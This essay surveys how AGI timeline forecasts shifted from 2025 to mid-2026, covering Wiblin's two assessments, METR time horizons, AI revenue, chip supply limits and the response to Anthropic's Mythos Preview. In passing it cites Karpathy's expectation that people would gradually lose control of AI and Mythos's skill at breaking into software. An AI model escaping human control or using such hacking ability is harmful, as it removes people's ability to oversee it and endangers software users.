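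Safety advocates worried most about how officials would act on the idea that AI had stalled. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, published on LessWrong, warned that this idea could lead to very poor decisions in Washington. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that preparations for transformative AI would seem less urgent, even though METR's time horizons were still growing fast. Ryan Greenblatt, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, thought most of this argument was about the wrong number, the median forecast. In his view, whether the median is 6 or 15 years away matters much less to policy than whether the chance of AI taking over its own research within three years is 20% or 50%.

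Later that year, Sacks said in a podcast conversation, transcribed in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), that Silicon Valley was pulling back from the "imminent AGI narrative", and gave Karpathy's interview as his example. He concluded from the interview that RL has limits and that people learn differently, which he thought was good news because AI and people would then complement each other.

Sacks got the number roughly right, but the conclusion he drew wasn't Karpathy's. Karpathy had listed the differences between models and people as faults, and expected engineers to fix them in about ten years. The result would be an AI that could do nearly any desk job, and he thought people would most likely lose control of it gradually. Sacks also doubted that anyone could predict what would happen beyond five or ten years, and Karpathy's forecast was for about ten. The podcast's publisher re-released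 the conversation in July 2026 (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay 2025*), two months after Karpathy joined Anthropic.

Krishnan's remark in December that "timelines keep expanding", which Transformer also quoted, was accurate for 2025, but basing policy on it would have been a mistake. The administration began to change course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials who had sneered at AI safety a year earlier were discussing government reviews of new models before release. President Trump had revoked a Biden order with similar aims on his first day back in office. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to about 120.

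Officials changed their minds because Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software, not because of a new AGI forecast. A model can be dangerous years before it can do every job, so even a correct forecast of AGI in 2035 would have been a poor reason to put off preparing.

### Wiblin's account in January and in July

Rob Wiblin tried to make sense of the whole debate twice, six months apart. In the first account, recorded on January 29, 2026, he accepted most of the evidence for longer timelines. He believed that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models had come from letting them think for longer, and that there weren't enough chips in the world to do that again. He said much the same about reinforcement learning. He also accepted that models didn't learn on the job, and that easier coding alone wouldn't automate AI research.

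But Wiblin thought it completely wrong to say that progress had stopped. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the best models had improved about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Models just behind the best were also cheap. Gemini 3 Flash came within a point or two of Gemini 3 Pro on most tasks for a quarter of the price. Wiblin had struggled to find a use for AI at the end of 2024 and now used it for hours a day, though one enthusiast's experience is weak evidence.

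He also cited a study of predictions that people with fairly short timelines made at the start of 2025. On average, their predictions about benchmarks were about right. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow about 2.5-fold to $16 billion, but it grew almost fivefold to $30 billion. The companies also made money on each extra customer, before counting the cost of research and training.

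Wiblin said he wasn't very confident in the argument for a slowdown, and his reason for doubt held up better than the argument. AI companies had found something else to scale each time the returns from scaling one thing diminished, and he didn't know whether they would do so again.

By July 3, Wiblin thought the January piece might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Opinion had already swung back while he was finishing it, after programmers discovered what Claude Opus 4.5 could do. He withdrew much of what he had said about the cost of inference because Redwood Research had found that agents cost about 3% as much as people. He even saw room for further gains, since a company could let a model think 30 times longer on an important task without paying more than it would for a person, though it could make that jump only once.

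Five things had moved Wiblin towards earlier dates: agents had become very useful about a year sooner than he expected, revenue had exploded, Anthropic was reporting that AI sped up its research, Mythos had jumped ahead of the trend, and inference cost less than he had thought. Time horizons had grown only as fast as he expected. AI's poor performance at messy work, such as running a café, was the one thing that pointed to later dates. Altogether, his timeline to AGI had shortened by about a year. He described his view of fully automated AI research like this:

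| Wiblin's view of fully automated AI research | In January 2026 | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| He would be shocked | 2027 | 2026 |
| Imaginable | 2028 | 2027 |
| Plausible | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

Over half a year, every date moved at least a year earlier, so the time until the first plausible year fell from about three years to a year and a half.

Wiblin also quoted Paul Christiano, a US government employee who had made major contributions to AI research. In March 2026, writing in a personal capacity, Christiano said the world was at around the 90th percentile of his forecasts from 2019 and 2021, presumably meaning that AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of the futures he had considered. He wrote that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against transformative AI arriving soon and that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends", but he didn't predict that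 it would arrive within four years.

Wiblin agreed and found it frightening. He had decided against signing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he now thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the drawbacks.

### What the measurements showed

Opinions about AI progress changed much more than measured progress did. In July Wiblin reported that the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster since the first reasoning model in September 2024. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but even the most pessimistic one shows AI improving as fast as ever in late 2025, when belief in a slowdown was strongest. The people who lengthened their timelines that autumn were mostly reacting to what AI couldn't yet do, or predicting a slowdown they had not observed.

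METR's time horizons were still doubling about every four months when the best models reached the top of its scale. By July 2026 METR hadn't been able to design harder tasks fast enough to keep up. The measurement that had done most to make short timelines credible could therefore no longer show whether the trend was continuing for the best models.

Wiblin also passed on a rule of thumb from METR that makes long horizons less impressive. When a model succeeds at half of a group of tasks, it typically manages a third of them every time, a third some of the time and a third never. Retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes manages, so even unlimited attempts would raise the success rate from 50% to only about 67%. A company that needed all the work done would still have to employ people for the last third.

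In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart (the unit distance problem). The conjecture was widely believed, so few mathematicians had been looking for a disproof. The model tried one approach after another until a technique from a distant branch of mathematics worked. Wiblin didn't change his forecast, because he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at maths. OpenAI also hadn't revealed how much computation it had used on open problems to get this one success. He would have been more impressed by a sudden insight, which training doesn't directly reward.

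The disproof is some evidence that language models can produce new ideas, although its ingredients were already scattered through the mathematical literature. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because nearly everyone in this debate expected AI to do best where a computer can check the answer. Ord had predicted that RL would produce deep but narrow skill, which is consistent with one model disproving a famous conjecture while another loses money running a café.

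The forecasters in the study Wiblin cited in January had underestimated revenue more than anything else. In July, Wiblin said revenue had since grown even faster than he or almost anyone else had anticipated. This growth is evidence against forecasts that demand for AI would level off in 2026. It can't show whose AGI forecasts are right, because nearly all the predicted dates are still in the future.

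### Chips, experiments and other reasons for later dates

In July Wiblin still saw a very real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s, in large part because of the limited supply of chips. The computing power available for AI was tripling every year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20%. AI companies had kept up partly by buying chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games and ordinary computers. Wiblin expected AI to be using a huge fraction of the world's supply by 2030.

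As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose AI uses 10% of all advanced chips, its use triples every year and total production grows by 50% a year. AI's share then doubles each year, reaching 80% after three years. In the fourth year, its use can't triple again. Even if every chip goes to AI, its use grows only 1.9-fold that year, and by at most 50% a year after that. Progress should then slow unless there is another way to improve AI by then.

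The same shortage of chips could limit progress once AI takes over AI research, as Erdil and Besiroglu had argued. If Anthropic replaced all its researchers with a future version of Mythos, it would have far more staff but no more chips for their experiments. Wiblin inferred from the system card for Mythos Preview that Anthropic considers computing power a much more important input to its research than staff.

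History also suggests that more research labour doesn't always mean faster progress. One researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. That is a 365-fold gain in productivity on those tasks, yet AI has progressed at a roughly constant pace for most of that time, because the problems have got harder. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without its research becoming radically faster. In the two months after Mythos Preview, which is too short a period to prove much, the company's models returned to their earlier rate of improvement even though employees were using Mythos heavily.

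Wiblin was unsure how tight this limit is. He thought fully automating a company's research might only double its speed, or might multiply it by 10 or 20, and these possibilities lead to very different timelines.

No one knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Sacks had argued on the podcast that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job, including choosing what to work on, would already have to be AGI, so it couldn't be the way to reach AGI. That follows only if an AI must be able to do every part of the job to improve itself. Wiblin thought that a very large number of fast AIs that were only adequate at some parts might be enough, and said he had no better idea of the answer than he had a year earlier.

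AI models may also lack some abilities altogether, such as learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations or having original ideas. The unit distance result slightly weakens the lack of original ideas as a reason for long timelines, at least in mathematics. It is also unclear how far skill at checkable work carries over to messy work. Wiblin suspected that the AI companies had measured this in their own experiments, but they hadn't published the results.
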